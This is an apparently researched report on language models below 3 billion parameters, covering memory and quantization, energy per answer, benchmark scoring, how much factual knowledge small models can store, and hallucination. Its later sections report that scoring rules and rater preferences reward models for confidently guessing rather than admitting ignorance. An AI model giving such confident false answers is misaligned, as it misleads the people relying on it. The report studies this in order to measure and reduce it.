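# Language models below 3 billion parameters: where answer quality degrades and whether efficiency can make up for it

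## What these models are and how their answers and energy use are measured

A small language model is one compact enough to run on a phone or a laptop. Like any language model, it predicts the next piece of text using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The best-known chatbots run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. "Small" has no agreed limit, but in this report it means fewer than about 3 billion parameters.

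People choose these models because they use little energy per answer, work without a network connection and keep private text on the device. But many small models get facts wrong, invent answers or stray from the task. Whether their low energy use can make up for these errors depends on how one measures both.

### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model then works in two phases, described in *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025), a study of eleven models on two single-board computers. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt. It computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache for use when processing later tokens. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and the processor's speed limits how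 fast it runs.

In the generation phase, the model produces one token, appends it to the text and produces the next. The device has to fetch the weights from memory again at each step, so memory speed determines how fast the model generates text. The cache avoids recomputing the whole text at each step, so the work of relating tokens to one another grows in proportion to the text's length rather than with its square.

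The number of tokens a model generates varies widely, partly because "reasoning" models write out long intermediate working before they answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, counted the tokens that two small models needed to complete its Intelligence Index, a set of tests (*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B generated 389 million tokens in reasoning mode. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, generated 12.6 million without reasoning and scored slightly higher, 17.9 against 16.3. Every token takes energy to generate, so a model's energy use depends on how much it writes as well as on its size.

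### Memory, quantization and active parameters

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 2 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes (GB) for its weights alone. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model's weights need 1 GB.

Real files are larger because quantized formats keep some parts at higher precision. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of models for extracting relations from text, puts a common 4-bit format at about 0.6 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 GB for 2 billion parameters, plus up to 0.5 GB of overhead for running on an ordinary processor. A model's name can also understate its size. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* model card, that "2B" model has 2.52 billion parameters, or 1.98 billion without the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Its weights therefore take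 5 GB at 16 bits and about 1.5 GB at 4 bits.

The numerical precision at which a model was tested matters when reading its results, because phones run quantized builds. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested its models without quantization. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) scored only builds of 4 bits or fewer, the ones a phone would load.

Some models also store far more parameters than they use at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, a built-in selector sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the parameters used for that token are called active. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, from the American company Liquid AI, stores about 8 billion parameters and activates around 1 billion per token. Artificial Analysis found that it finishes a standard answer in 5.7 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro, compared with 8.0 seconds for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B,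 which uses all its parameters for every token. The phone must still hold all 8 billion parameters, which take up close to 5 GB at 0.6 bytes each. This report counts total parameters, so LFM2.5-8B-A1B is well over the 3 billion limit.

### Watts, joules and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

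If we assume the iPhone draws 5 watts while it answers, LFM2.5-2.6B takes 8.0 seconds and uses 40 joules on the standard task of a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token reply. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has the same average score in the Artificial Analysis test, takes 21.4 seconds and uses 107 joules. A 15-watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for 1,350 replies from the first model or about 500 from the second.

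Energy per token is less clearly defined because it depends on which tokens are counted. Those 40 joules come to 0.16 joules per generated token, but 0.03 if the prompt's tokens are included. Any ratio of quality to energy per token also depends on this choice. Neither figure takes into account whether the reply was correct.

### Why 3 billion, and what others call small

The limit of 3 billion parameters is common among people who put models on phones, and *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile application, uses it too. Other researchers set the limit higher. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) stops at 4 billion, *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 million to 5 billion, and Abstreiter and colleagues give 10 billion as the typical ceiling. Sharma and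 Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, set the range at 1 to 12 billion and occasionally include models of about 20 billion. Their reliability table compares models of 8 and 12 billion parameters, so its conclusions are not evidence about a 1-billion model. They call the table's values representative and invite readers to substitute their own. Artificial Analysis, on its *MiniCPM5-1B* page, labels models of up to 4 billion parameters "tiny" and those from 4 to 40 billion "small".

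This report defines small models by parameter count because a definition based on devices changes with every new phone and compression method. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. It argues that parameter counts go out of date as hardware improves, and history supports this. *A Survey of Small Language Models* (Nguyen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a large language model in 2019. But under a device-based definition, even a model with 27 billion parameters could count as small. Such a model takes about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, but PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a version at roughly 1 bit per weight that takes 3.9 GB and fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.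 Including it would not help show how a low parameter count affects answers.

The best evidence on whether anything changes at 3 billion parameters comes from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters using the same recipe. Their average score on a broad set of tests rose from 27.4 to 56.5, just under 9 points for each doubling in size, with no sudden jump. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. However, the larger models also trained on more text, the series ends before 3 billion, and a smooth average can hide jumps in single skills. Still, the results give no reason to treat 3 billion as more than a convenient cutoff.

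### The models in use, and the ones studies still test

The table lists prominent small models of late 2026. The last column multiplies the parameters by 0.6 bytes.

| Model | Maker | Parameters (billions) | Available by | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | Liquid AI | 0.23 | June 2026 | 0.1 GB |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Alibaba | 0.8 | March 2026 | 0.5 GB |
| MiniCPM5-1B | OpenBMB | 1 | May 2026 | 0.6 GB |
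| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 | October 2026 | 1.0 GB |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Alibaba | 2 | March 2026 | 1.2 GB |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.5 | October 2026 | 1.5 GB |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | Liquid AI | 2.6 | August 2026 | 1.6 GB |

The estimates agree with other published figures. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives about 1 GB for LFM3-1.7B, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives under 2 GB for both Qwen models. A model needs more memory when it runs because the KV cache also takes up space. LFM2.5-2.6B occupied 2.3 GB on the iPhone.

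Much of the research concerns older models. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, dates from December 2023, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B from September 2024, and Google's Gemma 3 1B from 2025. *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, from September 2026, includes both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and an October study of data classification uses the same families. Models of similar size can perform very differently. Lu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 57.7% for DCLM-1B, trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, and 38.3% for Cerebras-GPT-1.3B, trained on 26 billion. A smaller model can also outperform a larger one on some tasks. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* announcement reports that its model scores 43.3 on a test of tool calling, where the model must issue correct commands to other software, while Gemma 3 1B, four times its size, scores 16.6. Gemma scores higher on instructions spread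 over several turns, 44.3 to 37.7. An error rate measured on a model from 2024 therefore reflects both its size and the limits of its training.

### Three ways for an answer to be bad

Suppose someone asks a model, in two sentences, to say when the Eiffel Tower was finished and what its first paying visitor had for lunch that day. The model replies: "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899. Its first paying visitor, a baker named Henri Dufour, had onion soup. The tower is in Paris. The tower is in Paris. The tower is in"

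The date is a factual error, a statement that contradicts checkable facts. The correct year is 1889. The details about the baker and the soup are a hallucination, a confident answer with no support where the model should have declined. Readers can't disprove the soup detail by looking it up, because there is no record of it. The remaining problems are structural weaknesses, which are faults in the form or course of the answer. The model ignored the two-sentence limit, repeated itself and stopped without an ending.

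A simple program can catch the repetition without any information about Paris, so structural faults are the easiest to detect. *Less Is More* gives examples from an application that required output in JSON, a rigid data format. Small models wrapped the JSON in formatting marks, translated its field names into the user's language or stopped partway through. Sometimes they produced valid JSON with wrong values in it, which a format check cannot detect.

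### How graders turn answers into scores

Exact match compares the answer with a reference. It is easy to run but strict. The answer "It was finished in 1889" fails against a reference of "1889" unless the grader first extracts the year. A small model's low score on a knowledge test may therefore partly reflect how it words its answers. Many multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by not having the model write an answer. The grader instead takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is how Lu and colleagues measured accuracy. But a model that cannot finish a sentence may still do well on such a test. Scores from this method can also change with how the software tokenizes the space after "Answer:", and *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning tiny models, cites swings in accuracy of up to 11% and changed rankings from this alone.

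For program code, graders run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model is given real bug reports, and graders run the project's own tests on its repairs. Scores still depend on the set-up. OpenBMB reports 46.4 for its MiniCPM5-2B and 6.0 for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. Liquid AI, which ran both models inside an agent program called OpenCode, reports 34.8 and 18.0 respectively. Each company reports a higher score for its own model than the other company does, so buyers have reason to discount both sets of figures.

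Summaries and free conversation have no single right answer, so researchers often use a second, usually larger, model as a judge. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) used several judges to grade twelve small models on 240 tasks. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share.

Measuring hallucination requires a grader that separates wrong answers from refusals. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, answers 60 incorrectly and declines 30 has a rate of 60/90, or 67%. The rate also counts simple errors, such as the answer 1899, because the model could have declined those questions too.

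Artificial Analysis combines several of these methods in its phone benchmark, a plain average of five tests. The tests cover tool calling, following instructions that a program can verify, factual knowledge (including the hallucination rate), multiple-choice science questions, and mathematics with answers checked symbolically. The company also warns that faults in the surrounding software, such as a parser that drops some tool calls, can look like faults in the model.

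### Why benchmarks for the largest models cannot rank small ones

Small models score at or near zero on many prominent benchmarks, partly because the chance of completing a task shrinks with every step it requires. If a task has 50 steps and one failed step ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of such tasks, and one at 98% completes 36%. At 90% and 80% per step, the completion rates are 0.5% and 0.001%. These last two models will most likely both score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, although one makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

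In OpenBMB's comparison of nine models, six score 0.0 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of long professional tasks. Two of the six are Qwen3.5-2B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, so the test doesn't distinguish between them, even though they score 77.5 and 31.4 on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions.

Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, which is the score expected from guessing. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25%, give or take about 3 points in a single run. The seven models in Liquid AI's table, none above 1 billion parameters, score between 22.3 and 30.6, too close to the guessing level to rank them. MMLU-Pro has a lower floor because its questions have up to ten options, and it does separate the models, with Qwen3.5-0.8B at 37.4 and Gemma 3 1B at 14.0.

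Better training can raise a small model's score from near zero. MiniCPM5-2B scores 19.6 on the same GDPval-AA v2, higher than every larger model in OpenBMB's table. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of long command-line tasks, Liquid AI measured 0.0 for LFM2.5-2.6B and 12.9 for the newer LFM3-1.7B, which has 35% fewer parameters.

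## Recalling facts: how size limits what a model can store

Better training can make up for a lower parameter count on some tasks, but it helps less with recalling facts, which are harder to compress than general rules. A model can work out 17 × 3 from a rule, but no rule gives the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, so the model has to guess unless its weights store that year. Researchers measure this stored knowledge with closed-book tests, in which the prompt contains a question but no reference text.

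### How facts share the weights

A model represents text as vectors, each a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. Training ties a fact to a direction in the space of these vectors, so no single weight contains the date 1889. A space of N dimensions has at most N directions at right angles to one another. Training text contains far more facts than that, so the model has to use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

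When the model reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact that overlaps with it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this interference. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.032 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,000. A fact's strength grows with the number of times the training text stated it, and the model can recall the fact if this strength exceeds the interference. Smaller models have more interference for every fact, so they first fail to recall the facts that the text stated least often. Smith and colleagues offer this as an explanation that fits their data, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

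A fact is easy for a model to recall only if the training text states it often, even when the subject is famous. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that models got the names of well-known places and institutions right 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages name a famous bridge but few give the year it opened, so a small model may describe the bridge fluently and still get the year wrong.

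### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. Because the choices were random, they could calculate the information exactly, at 47.6 bits per person, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. They then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of these people until each fact had appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, and used the models' probabilities to calculate how many bits the models had learned.

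The models filled closest to capacity stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Even removing the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, did not change the result.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, enough to describe 42 million of these people. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds at twice the largest size tested and that training is ideal. Less favorable conditions lower the total considerably. The table uses the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li measured to estimate the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model.

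| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | People a 1-billion model could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times, 16-bit or 8-bit weights | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, quantized to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 21 million |
| Seen 100 times, with seven-eighths of the text useless | 0.05 | 1 million |
| The same, with the useful text labeled by source | 0.5 | 11 million |

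The 4-bit row, the one that matters for phones, comes from applying one quantization method to models that were already storing as many facts as they could. A better method or a model with spare capacity may lose less. The last two rows show that useless text in the training data took up capacity that the biographies needed. Adding a simple marker, similar to a website's name, to the start of each useful passage recovered most of the loss. More repetition also helped, and when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, the useless text cut capacity by a factor of only 1.3.

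*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on data with no general pattern to learn. That would raise the 1-billion-parameter model's limit to 76 million people. For a real model, the training text matters more than which estimate is right, because the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, while the conditions in the table differ by a factor of forty.

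Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At the same density, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words would contain up to 3 billion bits. A 1-billion-parameter model with a capacity of 2 billion bits might not hold all of that even if it stored nothing else, and it also needs parameters for grammar, vocabulary and reasoning.

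### How recall rises with size and topic

Smith and colleagues tested recall by asking 38 working models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalog, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalog records, and another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score from 0 to 1.

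One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify. The other four checked it against human ratings, excluding the co-founder's. It agreed with the raters 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real, so its errors make the models look slightly worse than they are.

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. They come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and have 1 to 405 billion parameters. This formula fits their scores best:

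quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.054 with its reasoning mode off.

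The curve has a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. On the floor, models fill in a template. SourceVerify could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. On the ramp, quality rises almost linearly with the logarithm of size, and models often retrieve a real paper but get one of its details wrong. Near the ceiling, increasing size improves quality less. The highest score, 0.847, went to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

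Llama 3.2 1B, the only dense model below 3 billion parameters, scored 0.078. Gemma 3 4B did little better at 0.082.

For the Llama family, a straight line along the ramp rises by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters is 0.48 of a tenfold step, so it should add 0.11 to the 0.078 measured at 1 billion, giving about 0.19. Going from 3 to 70 billion is 1.37 steps and should add another 0.31, giving about 0.49. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.45 and 0.61.

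The prediction for 3 billion parameters is probably too high, because the line assumes that every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, while the sigmoid rises much more slowly near its floor. For a topic with 38,000 works, about the middle of the study's range, the sigmoid formula predicts a gain of 0.04 from 1 to 3 billion parameters and 0.33 from 3 to 70 billion. The line also reaches zero at just under 0.5 billion parameters and gives impossible negative values below that.

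Superposition could explain the floor. Extra parameters add dimensions in which to keep facts apart, but below some size, which differs between families, a model may have almost no dimensions to spare for facts as rare as these. A modest increase in size would then do little, because the model has stored almost nothing about these facts to begin with. The Qwen3 family fits this explanation, scoring 0.054 at 8 billion parameters and 0.227 at 14 billion. The study includes only one dense model under 3 billion parameters, so its data can't show where a family of small models would rise above the floor.

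### Scores on plain questions

Asking a model for references is a hard test because each answer contains several rare facts. Small models do better on questions that ask for a single fact, though how much better depends on the question.

Li tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding 89 ambiguous questions from the scoring. Li then fitted a trend to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of size, with a fitted value of 24.2% at 1 billion parameters and a gain of 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The trend predicts 32% at 3 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion, and about nine in ten models should fall within 8 points of it. Declining to answer earns no credit, so models that often decline can score lower than their stored knowledge would allow.

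A 1-billion-parameter model answers a quarter of the questions correctly, which is less than the 29% that a perfect score on the two easiest levels alone would give. The easiest level asks for facts such as the capital of Norway. By the third level, which includes the founding year of Hunan Normal University, models below 1 billion parameters score close to zero.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same split between common and rare facts. They had 31 models complete sentences about six kinds of fact. Models of 1.4 billion parameters or more got at least 85% of capitals and official languages right. But in Pythia, an older research family, every model of up to 2.8 billion parameters got 0% of book authors right.

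Developers rarely publish small models' scores on SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions. Results on PopQA, whose questions cover subjects from famous to obscure, partly make up for this. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested several small models on 500 PopQA questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (Ruscio and Thompson) | Llama 3.2 1B: 14.2% | Llama 3.1 8B: 28.0% |
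| Six kinds of fact (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Qwen3 0.6B base: 28% | Qwen3 14B base: 64% |
| Six kinds of fact (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Pythia 160M: 13% | Pythia 12B: 53% |
| Seven levels of obscurity (Li's trend line) | 1 billion parameters: 24% | 70 billion parameters: 54% |

Llama 3.2 3B scored 22.6% on PopQA, so even with three times the parameters, the model answered more than three in four questions incorrectly. Percentages from different rows are not comparable because each test has a different mix of easy and hard facts.

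### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it supply the answer. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage, with two wordings in each direction. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as retrievable only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly in most attempts.

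Gemma 3 1B failed both tests on 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B. Facts that were stored but irretrievable became more common with size, reaching 33% within the Gemma family, and they account for most of the errors of the largest commercial models. Small models mainly fail because they haven't stored the facts. Even if Gemma 3 1B could retrieve everything the storage test detected, it could answer at most 15% of these questions. The storage test could miss some facts, however, because it also relies on what the model writes.

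Ruscio and Thompson instead decoded the vectors in the models' middle layers just before the answer, and checked whether the first token of the right answer outscored those of similar wrong answers, such as other cities for a birthplace. On questions where Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose that token, it scored highest in 28% of cases with a trained decoder, compared with 14% with a control decoder trained on scrambled labels. Roughly one failure in seven therefore showed a trace of the right answer beyond what the control would produce.

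They also raised the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successes. In Llama 3.2 1B, this edit put the token first in 83% of failures but produced a fully correct answer in only 30.5%. Among Qwen3 base models, it put the right token first in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion. The edit can't serve as a repair because it requires knowing the answer. It also can't show that the model had stored the fact, since the edit itself supplies the missing support.

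In 28 cases, Llama 3.2 1B answered a question correctly in one prompt format but failed in another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied the late-layer state from the successful run into the failing one, the correct token ranked first in 75% of cases. Copying the state from a different question never worked. For these facts, the weights held enough information to answer, and whether the model answered correctly depended on the prompt format.

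Longer reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has stored, but it uses more tokens and so more energy. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but not on the most obscure questions. In the reference test, reasoning doubled Qwen3 8B's score to 0.107 but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.227 to 0.174. Neither result is evidence that reasoning can make up for facts a small model lacks.

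### Whether better training data can replace size

Small models have improved quickly on other tests, but Li found no clear improvement in factual recall at a fixed size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If capability per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as an influential estimate based on other benchmarks suggests, recall would have risen by 1.29 points a month. SimpleQA scores were also flat, though only ten models had usable ones.

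At the top of the uncertainty range, recall would improve by 4 points a year, about as much as from using 1.8 times as many parameters. That would be useful, but a 2-billion-parameter model would not soon match one with 70 billion.

Training on more text also helps only modestly. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times Pythia's 300 billion. In the test by Fouilhé and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model beat the 12-billion-parameter Pythia by only 11 points, despite also being slightly larger.

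Still, a flat trend doesn't prove that small models are full. Li argues that facts take up a fixed amount of space, so training cannot pack them more tightly, but developers may also have left capacity unused while they focused on reasoning and code. The biography experiments support this second explanation, since labeling and repeating the useful text increased how much a model of the same size retained. A small model could therefore work well for a developer who needs a limited set of facts, if the training data repeats them often. But better data cannot remove the limit on the total, so a small general-purpose model will lack most rare facts unless the prompt includes them.

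Mixture-of-experts models can store more facts without using more parameters for each token, but they need more memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that splitting a model into 32 experts reduced its capacity by a factor of only 1.3, although it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Li also found that total parameters predict these models' factual accuracy better than active parameters do. On Li's line, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which activates about 1 billion parameters per token, should answer about 39% of the questions, compared with 24% for a dense model of 1 billion parameters.

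## Guessing instead of declining: hallucination and training

A model that has not stored a fact, such as the year an obscure bridge opened, can avoid a false answer by saying that it doesn't know instead of guessing a plausible year. Whether it has stored the fact depends largely on its size, but its willingness to decline depends much more on how its developers trained it. Models of similar size differ enormously in how often they decline.

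### Why training rewards a guess

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages push models toward guessing. An extended version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

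Their argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognizing them. Any language model assigns a probability to each statement, so one can use it as a judge that accepts statements above some probability and rejects the rest. In the *Nature* version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that a model makes errors in writing at least about twice as often as it does in judging:

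error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of false ones. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern separates right birthdays from wrong ones, so the misjudgment rate is high for any birthday the text didn't mention, which makes the error rate high too. Spelling follows patterns, so even small models that invent dates rarely misspell words.

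The proof also gives a rule of thumb for facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds for models of any size, even if the text has no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know". A small model makes further errors on facts that the text repeated but its weights could not hold.

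Post-training could teach the model to decline in these cases, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit, and very little, for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions of a model that guess.

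OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made almost three times as many errors.

This is good evidence that accuracy rankings favor guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring systems and compare the results. Other explanations fit too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about benchmarks but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their preferences would learn to sound sure even if every leaderboard changed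 its scoring. Using another language model as the grader makes the problem worse.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, cites a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's claim that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer some questions, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, even a refusal.

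### Scoring with a penalty for errors

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 20 right. Model A guesses at everything else, while model B declines 60 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 25% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −60 | 0 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −220 | −40 |

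Accuracy does not distinguish the two models. With a penalty of 1 point per error, model B leads by 60 points. With a penalty of 3 points, it still leads, but both models score below 0, which is what a model that declined every question would score.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p and a wrong answer loses L points, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. Model B was right on half of the 40 questions it answered, so it breaks even at a penalty of 1 and loses points at 3.

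Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They tested this on SimpleQA with four large models and a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score per question from 0.18 to 0.30. With a stated penalty of 0, where the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two, accuracy also rose slightly.

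The experiment included no small models, and even the large ones were badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that in practice people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter.

### How often phone-sized models decline

AA-Omniscience, one of the five tests in the phone benchmark, measures both knowledge and willingness to decline. Its 6,000 short questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions are designed so that only an expert in the field should know the answers, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions. The model gets no search tool or reference text. It is told that it should answer only if confident and that declining is better than answering wrongly.

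The non-hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues group partly correct answers with refusals when they calculate that rate, so it is slightly lower than it would be if they counted only wrong answers and refusals.

In the August 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, no phone-sized model knew much. The best accuracy was 15%, from Ornith-1.0-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Non-hallucination scores varied far more:

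| Model | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 79% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two variants | 24% and 1% |

Size does not determine how often a model guesses. The Qwen model has more than three times as many parameters as LFM2.5-2.6B, but one of its variants gave a wrong answer to 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, despite the instructions. The two variants are the same model with and without reasoning, so turning reasoning on or off can also change how often a model declines.

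A comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models from Liquid AI gives stronger evidence for the role of training, because it holds size constant. *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, the company's announcement, describes an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The reward depends on the model's average score over several attempts at a question, and Liquid AI designed it to encourage the model to decline when its knowledge is unreliable. The company's results, listed on Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* page, imply the following split.

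| Share of questions | LFM2-8B-A1B (older) | LFM2.5-8B-A1B (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 7% | 9% |
| Wrong | 86% | 33% |
| Declined or partly right | 7% | 58% |

The newer model stores hardly any more facts than the older one, but it produces far fewer false statements. Liquid AI also extended the pretraining and added reasoning, so the reward may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop shows that training can eliminate most of a model's false statements without adding many more facts.

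In early 2026, the smallest models still often guessed when they did not know an answer. The Omniscience Index measures this as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, a news report on Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, gives the model an index of −83, so it must have answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly. With reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B scored −78 and Qwen3-8B scored −66. Liquid AI's version without reasoning scored −75, better than its reasoning model, which the company advises against using for tasks that depend on knowledge.

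### What declining leaves unanswered

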